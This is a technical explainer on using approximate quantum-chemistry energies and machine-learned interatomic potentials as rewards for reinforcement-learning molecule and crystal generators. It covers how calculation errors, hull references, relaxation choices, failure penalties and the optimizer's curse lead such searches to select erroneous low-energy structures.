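# Approximate quantum chemistry and machine-learned potentials as reward signals

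## How molecular energies are computed and why they serve as rewards

Quantum chemistry calculates how molecules and solids behave from the laws that govern electrons. Exact solutions exist only for the smallest systems, so chemists use approximations, and over the past two decades they have added machine-learned models that imitate these approximations with far less computation. They usually use either one to compute an energy, which is a single number for each arrangement of a set of atoms. Atoms tend to settle into arrangements with low energy, so the energy is a rough measure of stability. It is also a convenient score for a program that designs new molecules or crystals, and since at least 2020 researchers have trained such programs by rewarding them for low computed energy. But every practical method gets some energies wrong, so a program that searches for low values can end up with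 structures whose computed energy is low only because of an error.

### The energy surface of one small molecule

Ammonia has one nitrogen atom and three hydrogens. When the four nuclei are held at fixed positions and the electrons have settled around them, the molecule has a definite energy. The potential energy surface is the function that gives this energy for every set of nuclear positions. People often picture it as a landscape, with positions as points on a map and energy as height, although the positions in ammonia take twelve coordinates to specify instead of a map's two.

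The lowest point of this landscape, called a minimum, is a shallow pyramid with nitrogen at the tip. When the nitrogen moves through the plane of the hydrogens, the pyramid turns inside out like an umbrella, ending in a mirror-image minimum of the same energy. Halfway through, the molecule is flat, and this shape is the highest point on the easiest route between the two minima. Its height above them is the barrier, which Dral, Hou and colleagues (2026) put at 5.2 kcal/mol in *Can Machine Learning Potentials Be More Accurate Than the Methods They Are Trained On?*

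The force on each atom is the downhill slope of the surface at that point, $\mathbf{F}_i = -\partial E/\partial \mathbf{r}_i$. Relaxation computes these forces, moves the atoms a little way downhill, and repeats until the forces nearly vanish. This usually finds a nearby minimum, which need not be the lowest one. But in perfectly flat ammonia, symmetry leaves the nitrogen with no force out of the plane, so a relaxation that starts there stays on top of the barrier. Relaxation can also end in a false minimum, which is a dip in the approximate surface that a more reliable reference surface lacks.

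### Which energy differences matter

Chemists quote energies per mole of molecules, in kJ/mol or kcal/mol (1 kcal is 4.18 kJ). Materials scientists use electronvolts, and for crystals they divide by the number of atoms to get meV/atom. One kJ/mol is 10.4 meV, so the ammonia barrier of about 22 kJ/mol is about 227 meV.

Thermal energy, about 26 meV or 2.5 kJ/mol at room temperature, is the natural scale for judging energy differences between molecular arrangements. An arrangement that much higher in energy than another is still about 37% as common, while one 5.7 kJ/mol higher is a tenth as common. "Chemical accuracy", the usual target for a good calculation, means an error of at most 1 kcal/mol, or 43 meV.

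Competing crystal forms often differ in energy by less than that. Graphite is more stable than diamond by roughly 2 kJ/mol of carbon, or 20 meV/atom. Two crystal forms of the same organic molecule typically differ by a few kJ/mol per molecule. For a molecule of 20 atoms, a gap of 2 kJ/mol is only 1 meV/atom. An error of 10 meV/atom sounds small, but it would swamp that gap unless most of the error were the same in both forms and cancelled. Much of it often does cancel, so methods can rank structures better than their raw errors suggest, but it is hard to know in advance how much will cancel in a particular case.

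### From coupled cluster to force fields

All the methods below take the elements and positions of the atoms and return an energy, usually with forces. They differ in what else they need, and enormously in computing time. Husistein and Reiher (2026), in *A New Paradigm for Computational Chemistry*, timed one relaxation step for naphthalene, an 18-atom molecule, with a force field, nine learned potentials and density functional theory (DFT). The table adds a coupled-cluster timing from Fajen, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating CCSD(T) on Graphical Processing Units (GPUs)*, and a semi-empirical one from Simm, Pinsler and Hernández-Lobato (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Molecular Design Guided by Quantum Mechanics*. The molecules and machines differ, so only the orders of magnitude are meaningful.

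| Method | Needed besides elements and positions | Time for one evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Coupled cluster, CCSD(T) | charge, spin, basis set | almost 8 hours for the last stage alone (63 atoms, eight GPUs) |
| DFT | charge, spin, basis set, functional | 29 seconds (naphthalene, four processor cores) |
| Semi-empirical method | charge, spin | hundreds of milliseconds (10 atoms) |
| Machine-learned potential | nothing, or charge and spin | 29 to 471 milliseconds (naphthalene, four cores) |
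| Force field | usually a list of bonds | 0.15 milliseconds (naphthalene) |

**Wavefunction methods** describe the joint state of all the electrons. They start from the Hartree–Fock approximation, in which each electron responds only to the average field of the others, and then correct for how electrons avoid one another. CCSD(T), a form of coupled cluster, accounts for single and double excitations of electrons and estimates the effect of triples. It is commonly called the "gold standard" and often reaches chemical accuracy when one electron configuration dominates. The computation required grows as the seventh power of system size, so doubling the size of the molecule multiplies it by 128.

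A calculation needs a basis set as well as a method, and its accuracy depends on both. The basis set is the collection of functions from which the program builds its orbitals. In the ammonia calculations of Dral and colleagues, CCSD(T) with a small basis set gives a barrier of 8.5 kcal/mol, while Hartree–Fock with a large one gives 4.7, much closer to the best estimate of 5.2.

**Density functional theory** (DFT) replaces the full wavefunction with the electron density. It is exact in principle, but the exact formula for the exchange-correlation energy is unknown, so the user has to pick an approximate one, called a functional. PBE is a common choice, PBEsol is a version of it for solids, r2SCAN uses more information about the density, and hybrids mix in a share of exchange computed as in Hartree–Fock. Husistein and Reiher stress that DFT calculations can't be improved systematically and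 that their successes rest partly on errors that offset one another. Chemists trust a functional for a given job largely from experience. DFT's computing time grows roughly with the cube of system size. Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models*, used 6.6 billion core-hours for more than 140 million DFT calculations with a computationally demanding hybrid, or about 45 core-hours for a typical system of 50 atoms.

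**Semi-empirical methods** such as PM6 and GFN2-xTB still model the electrons explicitly, but they simplify or drop most of the terms that require the most computation and compensate with parameters fitted to experiments or more accurate calculations. In *The Enduring Relevance of Semiempirical Quantum Mechanics*, Moussa (2025) estimates that full quantum methods typically require more than a thousand times as much computation as semi-empirical ones, which in turn require more than a thousand times as much as force fields.

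**Machine-learned potentials** do not model electrons explicitly. Most compute the total energy as a sum of atomic contributions, each depending on the atom's neighbours within a cutoff distance. A neural network computes these contributions, and training adjusts it until its energies and forces match a large set of DFT results. A "universal" potential covers most of the periodic table. The cutoff can leave out long-range electrostatic forces, and many of these models do not account for charge or spin.

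The speed advantage of machine-learned potentials over DFT depends heavily on system size and on how one measures it. For a four-metal alloy, Hu and Turlo (2026), in *OptiMat Alloys*, estimated a speed-up of about 7,000 times for a 32-atom cell and over 3 million times for a 256-atom cell. *Revealing interstitial energetics in Ti-23Nb-0.7Ta-2Zr gum metal base alloy* (2025) gives a speed-up of more than 1,400 times for a different alloy with 250 atoms.

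**Force fields** are fixed formulas. Molecular force fields treat bonds and angles much like springs and add terms for twisting, electric charge and contact between atoms. Mishin (2021), in *Machine-learning interatomic potentials for materials science*, counts 10 to 20 fitted parameters in a typical traditional potential for materials and a thousand or more in a learned one. Having few parameters limits the accuracy of traditional potentials, but their built-in physics tends to keep the results sensible far from the fitted data, where learned potentials do poorly.

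Methods that took less compute used to be consistently less accurate. When *A Sobering Assessment of Small-Molecule Force Field Methods* (2017) compared the energies of different shapes (conformers) of 700 molecules, common force fields agreed poorly with DFT, and the semi-empirical method PM7 did clearly better. Learned potentials no longer fit this pattern. In the tests of *MACE-POLAR-1* (2026), their conformer errors were mostly below 0.5 kcal/mol, much smaller than those of semi-empirical methods. They are also catching up with traditional potentials in speed. The smallest model in *Universal Machine-learning Molecular Dynamics at the Speed of Empirical Potentials* (2026) ran about twice as fast as a traditional potential for carbon and copper.

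### Why energy makes an attractive reward

In reinforcement learning, a program tries things, receives a number called the reward for each result, and changes its behaviour to get higher rewards. The part that chooses what to do is called the policy, which here is the generator of molecules or crystals. In the work of Simm and colleagues, the policy takes atoms one at a time from a given supply and places each somewhere in empty space. The more the new atom lowers the energy, the higher the reward.

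Energy suits this role because a computer can calculate it without human input, and it needs no labelled examples. Prakash, Höllmer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator* that other ways of steering a crystal generator towards a property require that property for every training structure, while reinforcement learning requires only a reward that can be evaluated on the structures the generator produces. Energy is also based on physics rather than on rules of thumb about what a drug-like molecule looks like, which matters most for chemistry with no good dataset to learn from, such as many metal compounds.

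Speed limits which methods a designer can use to compute energies. Prakash and colleagues allow up to 100 relaxation steps for each candidate crystal. At the naphthalene timings above, 100 steps would take about 49 minutes with DFT and between 3 and 47 seconds with a learned potential. Training requires evaluating a great many candidates, so the reward nearly always comes from one of the faster methods.

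The policy, however, receives only the reward value. Reward exploitation means raising that value through errors or gaps in the reward without producing better molecules or materials. An error is a computed energy that is too low. A gap is something the designer wanted but the reward omits, such as whether the material is new.

### The two parts of the error

A learned potential can be wrong in two ways at once:

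$$E_\text{potential} - E_\text{real} = (E_\text{potential} - E_\text{DFT}) + (E_\text{DFT} - E_\text{real})$$

The first part of the error arises because the model doesn't reproduce DFT exactly. The second part is DFT's own error, which the model learns from its training data and which would remain in full even if the model matched DFT perfectly.

Either the potential's error in reproducing its reference method or the reference method's own error can dominate. Dral and colleagues trained a potential on three functionals for malonaldehyde, a small molecule in which a hydrogen moves between two oxygens. Along the hydrogen's path, the potential differed from the functional it was trained to reproduce by about 0.01 kcal/mol on average, while the three functionals differed from coupled cluster by 0.46 to 0.84 kcal/mol. For this molecule, almost all the error therefore comes from DFT. The same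 pattern seems to hold, less strongly, for reactions in general. *Reactive Chemistry at Unrestricted Coupled Cluster Level* (2025) reports that switching from DFT to coupled-cluster training data improved predicted barriers by over 0.1 eV, about four times thermal energy.

The error relative to DFT is harder to ignore with universal potentials. Hu and Turlo compared three of them with DFT and found average errors in formation energy of up to 14 meV/atom for 28 alloys. On a benchmark of about 257,000 varied structures, the average error in a related measure of stability was below 30 meV/atom. That is good for models that cover such a wide range of materials, but it is the same size as the energy difference between graphite and diamond.

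An average also doesn't show how much the first part of the error grows outside the training data, where an optimizer can go. Across its test geometries, the most accurate version of the ammonia potential of Dral and colleagues differed from the near-exact energies by an average of 0.017 kcal/mol. Its training data included angles between the N–H bonds only down to 86°. When they squeezed the molecule further, to 78°, the error rose to 0.52 kcal/mol, although actual quantum calculations with the same recipe stayed within 0.016 kcal/mol of the near-exact energies.

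Researchers now disagree about whether the second part sets a hard limit. *OrbNet Denali* (2021) treats the accuracy of the DFT method as an upper bound for any model trained on its results, and most of the field has agreed. Dral and colleagues exceeded that bound for malonaldehyde by making the share of exact exchange an input to the potential, then using two coupled-cluster energies to choose the best share. The average error along the path fell to 0.14 kcal/mol, lower than for any of the training functionals. The team leaves open whether this can work for universal potentials, so the bound is still the safer assumption for those.

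A DFT check can therefore detect only part of the error. Suppose a generator's reward comes from a potential trained on PBE results, and someone recomputes its best candidates with PBE. The comparison measures only the potential's departure from PBE, because PBE's own error is in both numbers. The check will identify a crystal that only the potential makes too stable, but not one that PBE itself makes too stable.

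Two common safeguards for machine-learned potentials don't detect errors in the reference method. One is a committee, a set of separately trained potentials whose disagreement serves as an estimate of error. If all of them were trained on PBE calculations, they can agree because they reproduce the same PBE errors. The other is active learning, which picks new structures for reference calculations and retrains the potential on the results. This brings the potential closer to the reference method but doesn't correct that method's errors. Coupled cluster can reveal those errors for a small molecule, but it requires too much computation for most crystals. The remaining checks are experiments or a different functional, which may well have the same error.

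## Turning an energy into a reward

Even a perfectly accurate energy would make a poor reward if used unchanged. Most of a molecule's total energy comes from its separate atoms rather than the bonding between them. With all electrons counted, a lone hydrogen atom has an energy of −0.5 hartree (1 hartree is 27.2 eV), a carbon atom about −38 and an oxygen atom about −75. Joining one carbon, one oxygen and two hydrogens into formaldehyde lowers the total by only about 0.6 hartree. A generator rewarded for low total energy would therefore learn to pick heavy elements and as many atoms as it was allowed. Designers have to subtract a reference energy first, and their choice of reference largely determines what the generator learns.

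### Subtracting the separate atoms

In the 2020 work of Simm and colleagues, the policy adds an atom of element $e$ to the unfinished structure $C_t$ and receives the reward

$$r = -\left[E(C_{t+1}) - E(C_t) - E(e)\right],$$

with all three energies computed by PM6. This is the energy released when the new atom joins the structure. When the rewards for a whole molecule are added up, the energies of the unfinished structures cancel. What remains is the energy of the separate atoms minus the energy of the finished molecule, which doesn't depend on the order of placement. (Strictly, this holds only if later rewards count in full. The training runs discounted them by 1% per step, so order mattered a little.)

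The policy receives a reward at every step, so subtracting $E(e)$ matters even though the fixed supply of atoms gives every finished molecule the same composition. If the reward were $-E(C_{t+1})$, the energy of the first atom would count again at each later step. Ignoring bond energies, building formaldehyde in the order O, C, H, H would give a total reward of roughly 415 hartree, and the order H, H, C, O only 155. The policy could gain 260 hartree by placing the heavy atoms first but less than 1 by bonding them correctly, so it would mostly learn the order.

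The corrected reward still doesn't ensure that the policy builds a single valid molecule. Simm and colleagues found that the policy reached 90% of the best possible total reward after 12,000 steps, but that the last 10% determined whether a structure was chemically valid. With the atoms of C₃H₈O, the policy sometimes built two separate molecules, because the reward doesn't require a single one. The supply of atoms can also be unsuitable. *Symmetry-Aware Actor-Critic for 3D Molecular Design* (Simm, Pinsler and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up that drew supplies at random, discarded any with an odd number of valence electrons, because those atoms can't form a molecule with all its electrons paired.

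Placing single atoms is slow and kept these molecules small. In *Scalable Fragment-Based 3D Molecular Design with Reinforcement Learning*, Flam-Shepherd, Zhigalin and Aspuru-Guzik (2022) let the policy attach whole fragments, such as rings and amino acids. Their reward is the same energy difference with a fragment in place of the atom. It is the sum of the two parts' PM6 energies minus the energy of the joined structure. The calculation omits from each part the hydrogen that the new bond replaces. The policy built molecules of more than 100 atoms, though the team warns of low diversity once training has converged.

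All these tasks fix the atoms in advance or draw them at random. If the generator can choose its own elements, comparing its structure's energy with that of separate atoms is too easy a test, because almost any bonded arrangement has a lower energy. The reward for a new crystal has to compare its energy with those of other solids.

### Energy above hull

The usual starting point for crystals is the formation energy, which compares a compound with the pure elements. Materials Project's *Phase Diagrams (PDs)*, part of the documentation of a large open database of computed materials, gives barium titanate as an example:

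$$\Delta E_f = E(\text{BaTiO}_3) - \mu_\text{Ba} - \mu_\text{Ti} - 3\mu_\text{O},$$

where each $\mu$ is the energy per atom of the pure element. Dividing by the five atoms in the formula gives the formation energy per atom.

A compound with a negative formation energy will not separate into its elements, but it may still separate into other compounds. In *Review of computational approaches to predict the thermodynamic stability of inorganic solids*, Bartel counted 85,014 compounds in the Materials Project, each in its lowest-energy known structure. About 55% of them had a negative formation energy but were unstable. A generator rewarded for formation energy alone could score very well by producing such unstable compounds.

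The convex hull takes the other compounds into account. For two elements, it can be pictured as a string stretched underneath a plot of every known phase's formation energy per atom against composition. The phases that touch the string are stable, and the straight stretches between them give the energies of mixtures of two neighbouring phases. A crystal's energy above hull is its vertical distance from the string, which is the energy per atom it would release by separating into the most stable combination of known phases. With three or more elements the string becomes a surface, but the definition is the same.

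In a hypothetical system, elements A and B each have a formation energy of zero, and the one known compound, AB, is at −1.0 eV/atom. A generator proposes A₃B at −0.45 eV/atom. Four atoms of A₃B can separate into two atoms of pure A and two atoms' worth of AB, whose average energy is (2 × 0 + 2 × −1.0)/4 = −0.5 eV/atom. The candidate therefore lies 0.05 eV/atom above the hull. If the database had no entry for AB, the only competitors would be the pure elements, the hull would be flat at zero, and the same crystal, with the same energy, would appear 0.45 eV/atom below the hull. A missing reference can therefore make a candidate look like a breakthrough, and a later section describes a generator that found such gaps.

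Conventions for the energy above hull differ. Bartel defines it as zero for every stable compound, because the compound is part of the hull, and uses "decomposition energy" for how far the compound lies below a hull drawn without it. The reward functions discussed here leave the candidate out of the hull, so their "energy above hull" can be negative.

The hull also describes materials at zero temperature and pressure, and Bartel notes that chemists have made many thousands of materials that lie above it in DFT calculations. Designers therefore usually accept crystals up to some distance above the hull, often 0.1 eV/atom, and call them metastable.

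The simplest reward is then $-E_\text{hull}$. *CrystalReasoner* (2026) lists its drawbacks: it gives no value when the calculation fails, one extreme value can dominate a batch, and an improvement of 0.01 eV/atom earns as much far from the hull as close to it. The replacement is

$$R = 1 - \frac{E_\text{hull}}{2E_0} \ \text{ for } E_\text{hull} \le E_0, \qquad R = \frac{E_0}{2E_\text{hull}} \ \text{ for } E_\text{hull} > E_0,$$

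where $E_0$ sets the energy scale. The reward falls steeply near the hull and flattens out for very unstable crystals. Below the hull it keeps rising without limit, on the grounds that such crystals are what the search is for. Prakash and colleagues made the opposite choice: their stability term is $-E_\text{hull}$ cut off at 0 and −1, so a crystal gains nothing by going below the hull. The example of A₃B shows how much this matters. With $E_0$ at 0.1 eV/atom, the *CrystalReasoner* formula gives the candidate 0.75 when AB is among the references and 3.25 when it is missing. With the cut-off, the reward goes only from −0.05 to 0.

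### Using one method for every energy

A hull distance is a small difference between large energies, so it is only useful if the errors in the candidate and reference energies cancel. Suppose a method makes every B atom in a compound 0.4 eV too stable. The formation energy of the candidate, A₃B, then falls from −0.45 to −0.55 eV/atom, and that of AB falls from −1.0 to −1.2. The hull at A₃B's composition drops from −0.5 to −0.6, so the candidate is still 0.05 eV/atom above it. But if the reference energies come from an accurate method instead, A₃B seems to lie 0.05 eV/atom below the hull.

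In real calculations, errors cancel only partly. For 135 reactions in which two simple oxides combine into a more complex one, Bartel reports an average DFT error of 24 meV/atom, about a tenth of the uncorrected error for forming compounds from their elements. Bartel recommends computing the candidate exactly as the database entries were computed, or recomputing all the competing phases.

Energies from different methods can be combined with some care. Materials Project's *GGA/GGA+U/r2SCAN Mixing* describes how the database combines r2SCAN energies with older ones from GGA functionals, the family that includes PBE. The database takes the r2SCAN energy difference between two structures of the same composition and adds it to the older energy of the more stable one, so it never directly compares absolute energies from the two methods. It builds a hull from r2SCAN formation energies only if r2SCAN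 results exist for every phase that was stable on the older hull.

The same problem arises when a machine-learned potential supplies the reward. Prakash and colleagues avoid it by using a hull computed with the same potential that scores their candidates. *CrystalFormer-CSP* (Cao, Ou and Wang, 2025) scored known crystals with a learned potential called Orb against the hull of a DFT database. The known structure of vanadium pentachloride (VCl₅), which the paper treats as a stable reference crystal, came out 0.487 eV/atom below the hull, probably because the two sets of energies don't match. This did little harm because the task was to find the best structure for a given formula, and an offset shared by all structures of that formula doesn't change their ranking. But a generator free to choose the formula could gain about 0.5 eV/atom of reward just by proposing vanadium chlorides.

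### Scoring before or after relaxation

A generated crystal is rarely at a minimum of the energy surface. The reward can use the crystal's energy either as generated or after relaxation.

*Reinforcement Fine-Tuning for Materials Design* (Cao and Wang, 2026) scored crystals as generated, without relaxing them first. In the base generator, 44.7% of 1,000 samples were within 0.1 eV/atom of the hull. Relaxing those samples raised the share to 57.8%, while fine-tuning the generator instead raised it to 73.4% without relaxation. With this kind of reward, the generator learns good geometry along with good chemistry, and skipping relaxation saves a great deal of computation. But the reward also rejects promising compounds whose atoms are slightly misplaced, since a small displacement can add more energy than the hull distances being compared. It also requires the potential to evaluate strained structures,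 which tend to be scarce in its training data.

Scoring after relaxation removes most of this strain and gives a fairer test of the compound, but the policy then receives credit for a structure it didn't produce. Cao, Ou and Wang, for example, compute the reward's energy from the relaxed crystal, while their update makes the original, unrelaxed one more likely. A generator trained this way can produce poor geometry because the relaxation repairs it before scoring. Relaxation itself searches for low energy, so it can also move a reasonable structure into a false minimum. It can miss an instability too, because a highly symmetric crystal, like the flat ammonia molecule, may have no force pushing it off the top of a barrier and so pass as relaxed.

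"After relaxation" can mean different things. Prakash and colleagues allow up to 100 steps and let the unit cell change along with the atoms. *CrystalReasoner* stops after 20 steps during training and allows 300 only when it exports candidates for DFT. A short limit favours crystals that start near a minimum, so it restores some of the pressure towards good geometry.

*Let CSP Be Your ANCHOR* (2026) found that letting the unit cell relax, instead of holding it fixed, raised the share of one generator's crystals that were metastable, unique and novel at once (mSUN) from 38.5% to 47.6%. This choice can also reverse the ranking of two models. One fine-tuned generator scored below its starting model with fixed cells (4.7% against 5.6%) but slightly above it with free cells (12.0% or 11.4% against 11.1%).

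### Staying close to the starting generator

Most crystal generators learn from a database of known materials before any reinforcement learning. If training then maximized the reward alone, the best policy would produce only the single highest-scoring crystal, over and over. Cao and Wang instead maximize

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[r(x) - \tau \ln \frac{p(x)}{p_\text{base}(x)}\right],$$

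where $p(x)$ is the probability that the policy generates crystal $x$, $p_\text{base}(x)$ is the probability under the original generator, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

This objective has an exact optimum:

$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p_\text{base}(x)\, e^{r(x)/\tau},$$

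with $Z$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute $r(x) = \tau \ln [Z p^*(x)/p_\text{base}(x)]$ into the objective. It becomes $\tau \ln Z$ minus $\tau$ times the KL divergence between $p$ and $p^*$. That divergence is never negative, and it vanishes only when the two distributions are the same.

With $r = -E_\text{hull}$, the optimum resembles the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics, in which a state of energy $E$ has a probability proportional to $e^{-E/kT}$. Cao and Wang note that $\tau$ acts as a temperature and that the objective is a kind of free energy, which balances low energy against variety. Unlike the Boltzmann distribution, the optimum includes the factor $p_\text{base}$, so the fine-tuned generator keeps the biases it learned from its training data. The Boltzmann distribution also uses the total energy, whereas the reward is per atom.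 Cao and Wang set $\tau$ to 0.1 eV/atom, which for a cell of ten atoms corresponds to a $kT$ of 1 eV, or about 11,600 K. The target distribution therefore gives high-energy structures far more probability than thermal equilibrium at room temperature would.

Large errors in the reward can greatly distort the optimal distribution. When AB is missing from the references, the reward for A₃B rises by 0.5 eV/atom, and that crystal's weight in the distribution grows by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148. An error of 1 eV/atom would give a factor of 22,000. The penalty protects against crystals that the base generator would almost never produce, but a large enough error can outweigh even a very small $p_\text{base}$. Raising $\tau$ reduces the effect of both errors and real differences in stability. Training may stop well short of the optimum (Cao and Wang fine-tuned for 100 to 200 steps), so the formula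 gives the direction of training more reliably than its result.

### A group of four crystals

The policy still needs a rule for turning rewards into changes in its parameters. Several recent crystal generators use group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each sample against others generated under the same conditions. For a group with rewards $r_1, r_2, \dots$, the advantage of sample $i$ is

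$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Training makes choices that led to a positive advantage more likely and those that led to a negative one less likely. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change any probability by more than a set fraction in one update, but many updates in the same direction can add up to a large change.

The table shows this for four crystals with the reward $-E_\text{hull}$. In the last two columns, the potential has a false minimum and wrongly puts crystal 4 at 0.90 eV/atom below the hull.

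| Crystal | Energy above hull (eV/atom) | Advantage | Energy above hull with the error | Advantage with the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | +1.07 | 0.05 | −0.46 |
| 2 | 0.10 | +0.53 | 0.10 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.15 | −0.69 |
| 4 | 0.30 | −1.60 | −0.90 | +1.73 |

A single error makes the worst crystal the only one that training reinforces. The best real candidate now has a negative advantage, so the update makes it less likely. Dividing by the standard deviation limits the damage, since it keeps every advantage in a group of four at or below $\sqrt{3}$ (about 1.73), however extreme the energy.

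The same division magnifies small differences. Four crystals at 0.100, 0.101, 0.102 and 0.105 eV/atom would receive the advantages in the third column, as though the gaps were fifty times larger. Gaps of a few meV/atom are well within the error of a universal potential, unless most of that error cancels within the group. Cao and Wang subtract a running average of past rewards and don't divide by the spread, which keeps small differences small but also leaves a huge false reward at its full size.

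Subtracting the mean removes any constant added to all the rewards in a group. *Open Materials Generation with Inference-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Höllmer and Martiniani, 2026) generates every group for one fixed composition, so all its members share the same elemental energies and the same hull energy. Raw energy per atom then gives the same advantages as energy above hull. In Prakash and colleagues' work, members of a group start from the same random noise but can end up with different elements, so the reward needs a hull.

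### When a calculation fails

Some calculations give no usable energy. The iterative calculation of the electronic structure may not converge, or the relaxation may break the structure apart. The reward function still has to return a value, and the policy will adapt to that value.

**A penalty** is the most common response to a failed calculation. PM6 calculations converge unreliably when atoms are very close together or far apart, so Simm and colleagues give the minimum reward of −0.6 and end the attempt whenever the policy places an atom less than 0.6 Å or more than 2.0 Å from the others. This keeps the policy to structures where PM6 converges more reliably, but it also rules out some real molecules, such as sodium chloride, whose bond is about 2.4 Å long. A penalty makes sense when the failure comes from overlapping atoms. But quantum calculations also tend to fail for compounds with several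 competing electronic states, including many with transition metals, and a penalty would teach the generator to avoid those even when they are stable.

The penalty for a failed calculation has to fit the scale of the other rewards. *CrystalReasoner* assigns zero to a failure, which is the worst possible score under its formula. Zero would be the best possible score under a reward of $-E_\text{hull}$ cut off at the hull, so a generator could maximize its reward by producing only failures. If the penalty is very harsh, training mostly teaches the policy to avoid failure and hardly distinguishes between a crystal at 0.05 eV/atom and one at 0.15. For example, if crystal 4 in the table fails and receives −1, the other three have advantages of +0.70, +0.57 and +0.45.

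**Skipping** the sample keeps a failure from distorting the advantages of the others. Crystals 1 to 3 are compared only with one another and have advantages of +1.22, 0 and −1.22. The failed crystal has an advantage of zero, level with crystal 2 and above crystal 3. Because a failure now gets a higher advantage than a below-average crystal, a policy can drift towards structures that never receive a score. Prakash and colleagues skip crystals with fewer than 12 reference phases near the hull, because they consider a stability score unreliable there but not necessarily wrong. They penalize crystals made of a single element, because these always have few references and the policy could otherwise drift towards them.

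**Retrying** with more steps or different settings is the fairest option for crystals that are merely difficult, but it takes the most computing time. If the program keeps the lowest energy from several attempts, difficult crystals get more chances at a low value than easy ones, and some of those values will be errors. Using a fixed sequence of settings and accepting the first converged result, whatever its energy, avoids that bias.

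This problem is harder to notice with machine-learned potentials. A quantum calculation on an absurd structure often fails visibly, but a learned potential will usually return an energy for any set of positions, so the designer has to decide which energies to treat as failures. Prakash and colleagues treat any energy more than 0.1 eV/atom below the hull as a breakdown of the potential and give it the minimum reward. This rule catches only errors that put the energy implausibly far below the hull. A false minimum that puts a crystal just below the hull still receives the full reward for stability, and one that puts it slightly above the hull receives almost as much.

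## Why a search for low energies selects the errors

A search for low energies keeps the candidates with the lowest computed energies. A computed energy can be low because the structure is stable or because the calculation underestimated it, and the lowest values usually have both causes. Underestimates are therefore more common among the candidates the search keeps than among all those it evaluates. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the same thing happens whenever someone chooses among options by their estimated value. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen option is on average worse than its estimate. They wrote about business decisions, but the same argument applies to energies.

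### The lowest of many candidates

Suppose that the candidates' true energies follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $t$, and that the method adds an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. The computed energies then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{s^2+t^2}$. Let $m(N)$ be the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. The lowest of $N$ computed energies lies on average $m(N)\sqrt{s^2+t^2}$ below the mean. With normal distributions, a fixed fraction of that distance, $s^2/(s^2+t^2)$, is on average error. The winner's computed energy is therefore too low by an average of

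$$m(N)\,\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+t^2}}.$$

The table gives the results for $t = 50$ and $s = 20$ meV/atom, rounded to the nearest meV.

| Candidates | $m(N)$ | Winner's computed energy below the mean | Winner's true energy below the mean | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.51 | 135 | 116 | 19 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 207 | 179 | 29 |

This effect is fairly mild, since about 86% of the apparent gain is real and a larger search still finds better structures. But the result depends on the true spread, $t$. If training has already made most candidates similarly good, so that $t$ is only 10 meV/atom, the computed energy of the winner among 10,000 is 69 meV/atom too low, and 80% of its apparent advantage is error.

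Accepting everything below a cutoff has a similar effect. If $s$ is again 20 meV/atom, a crystal whose true energy is 20 meV/atom above the cutoff passes about 16% of the time. When it passes, its computed energy is about 30 meV/atom too low on average.

Smith and Winkler shrink each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, which in the example means removing 14% of each candidate's distance from the mean. Shrinking corrects the predicted energy, but it can't change the ranking unless some candidates have larger expected errors than others. It does change which crystals look stable. If the average candidate lies 150 meV/atom above the hull, a crystal has to score 24 meV/atom below the hull to have an even chance of really being on or below it. *CrystalJev* (2026) found a similar shift in a standard benchmark. For potentials trained on Materials Project data, the score that gave a crystal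 an even chance was between 0.3 and 54 meV/atom below the hull, depending on the potential. For potentials trained on larger datasets, it was within 2.2 meV/atom of the hull. Bias in the potentials may explain part of the shift.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) derives the same formula for language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep the version with the best score. Hu and Tang measured how much of the winner's advantage was real in nine settings, and the measured share differed from the formula's prediction by 0.064 on average. The formula overestimated the real share where the true effects included occasional extreme values.

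### Rare large errors

Now suppose the method also scores one structure in 1,000 a further 500 meV/atom too low, regardless of its stability. A list of 10,000 candidates will contain about ten such structures. Their computed energies cluster around 500 meV/atom below the mean, while the best of the other candidates is only about 207 meV/atom below it, so these ten fill the top of the list. On average, they are no more stable than ten candidates picked at random.

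This fault is hard to detect from the usual statistics. It raises the mean absolute error only from 16.0 to 16.4 meV/atom, and a test set of 1,000 structures has a 37% chance of containing no example of it.

Real errors can have a similar distribution. *Impact of non-normal error distributions* (Pernot, Huang and Savin, 2020) compared a learned model with MP2, a relatively simple correction to Hartree–Fock, on 6,211 small molecules. Relative to coupled cluster, the average errors were nearly equal: 1.26 kcal/mol for the learned model and 1.31 for MP2. But the largest 5% of errors exceeded 4.7 kcal/mol for the learned model and 3.35 for MP2.

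That model was trained on only 1,000 molecules. Current potentials are far better but still fail occasionally. *Surface Stability Modeling with Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2025) tested predictions of the energy needed to split a crystal along a plane. Most potentials were wrong by more than 100% for fewer than 0.5% of structures. Potentials trained on a single large dataset failed this way slightly more often than versions trained on combined datasets. However, their errors in these cases were smaller, averaging 181–252% instead of 695–878%, so the potential with fewer failures could be the worse choice for a search.

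Benchmarks can also hide the worst cases. *Matbench Discovery* (2023) replaces any prediction that is wrong by 5 eV/atom or more with a dummy value and counts the crystal as unstable. This is reasonable when the correct energy is known. A reward function has no correct energy to compare with, so a crystal whose predicted energy is too low by that much goes to the top of the list.

A low average error on a test set is therefore weak evidence that a potential is safe to optimize against. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) proves that a model can be accurate on average, and change little when retrained on fresh data, yet still overstate the value of the decisions it recommends. It matters more how often the potential greatly underestimates the energy of structures the generator can reach.

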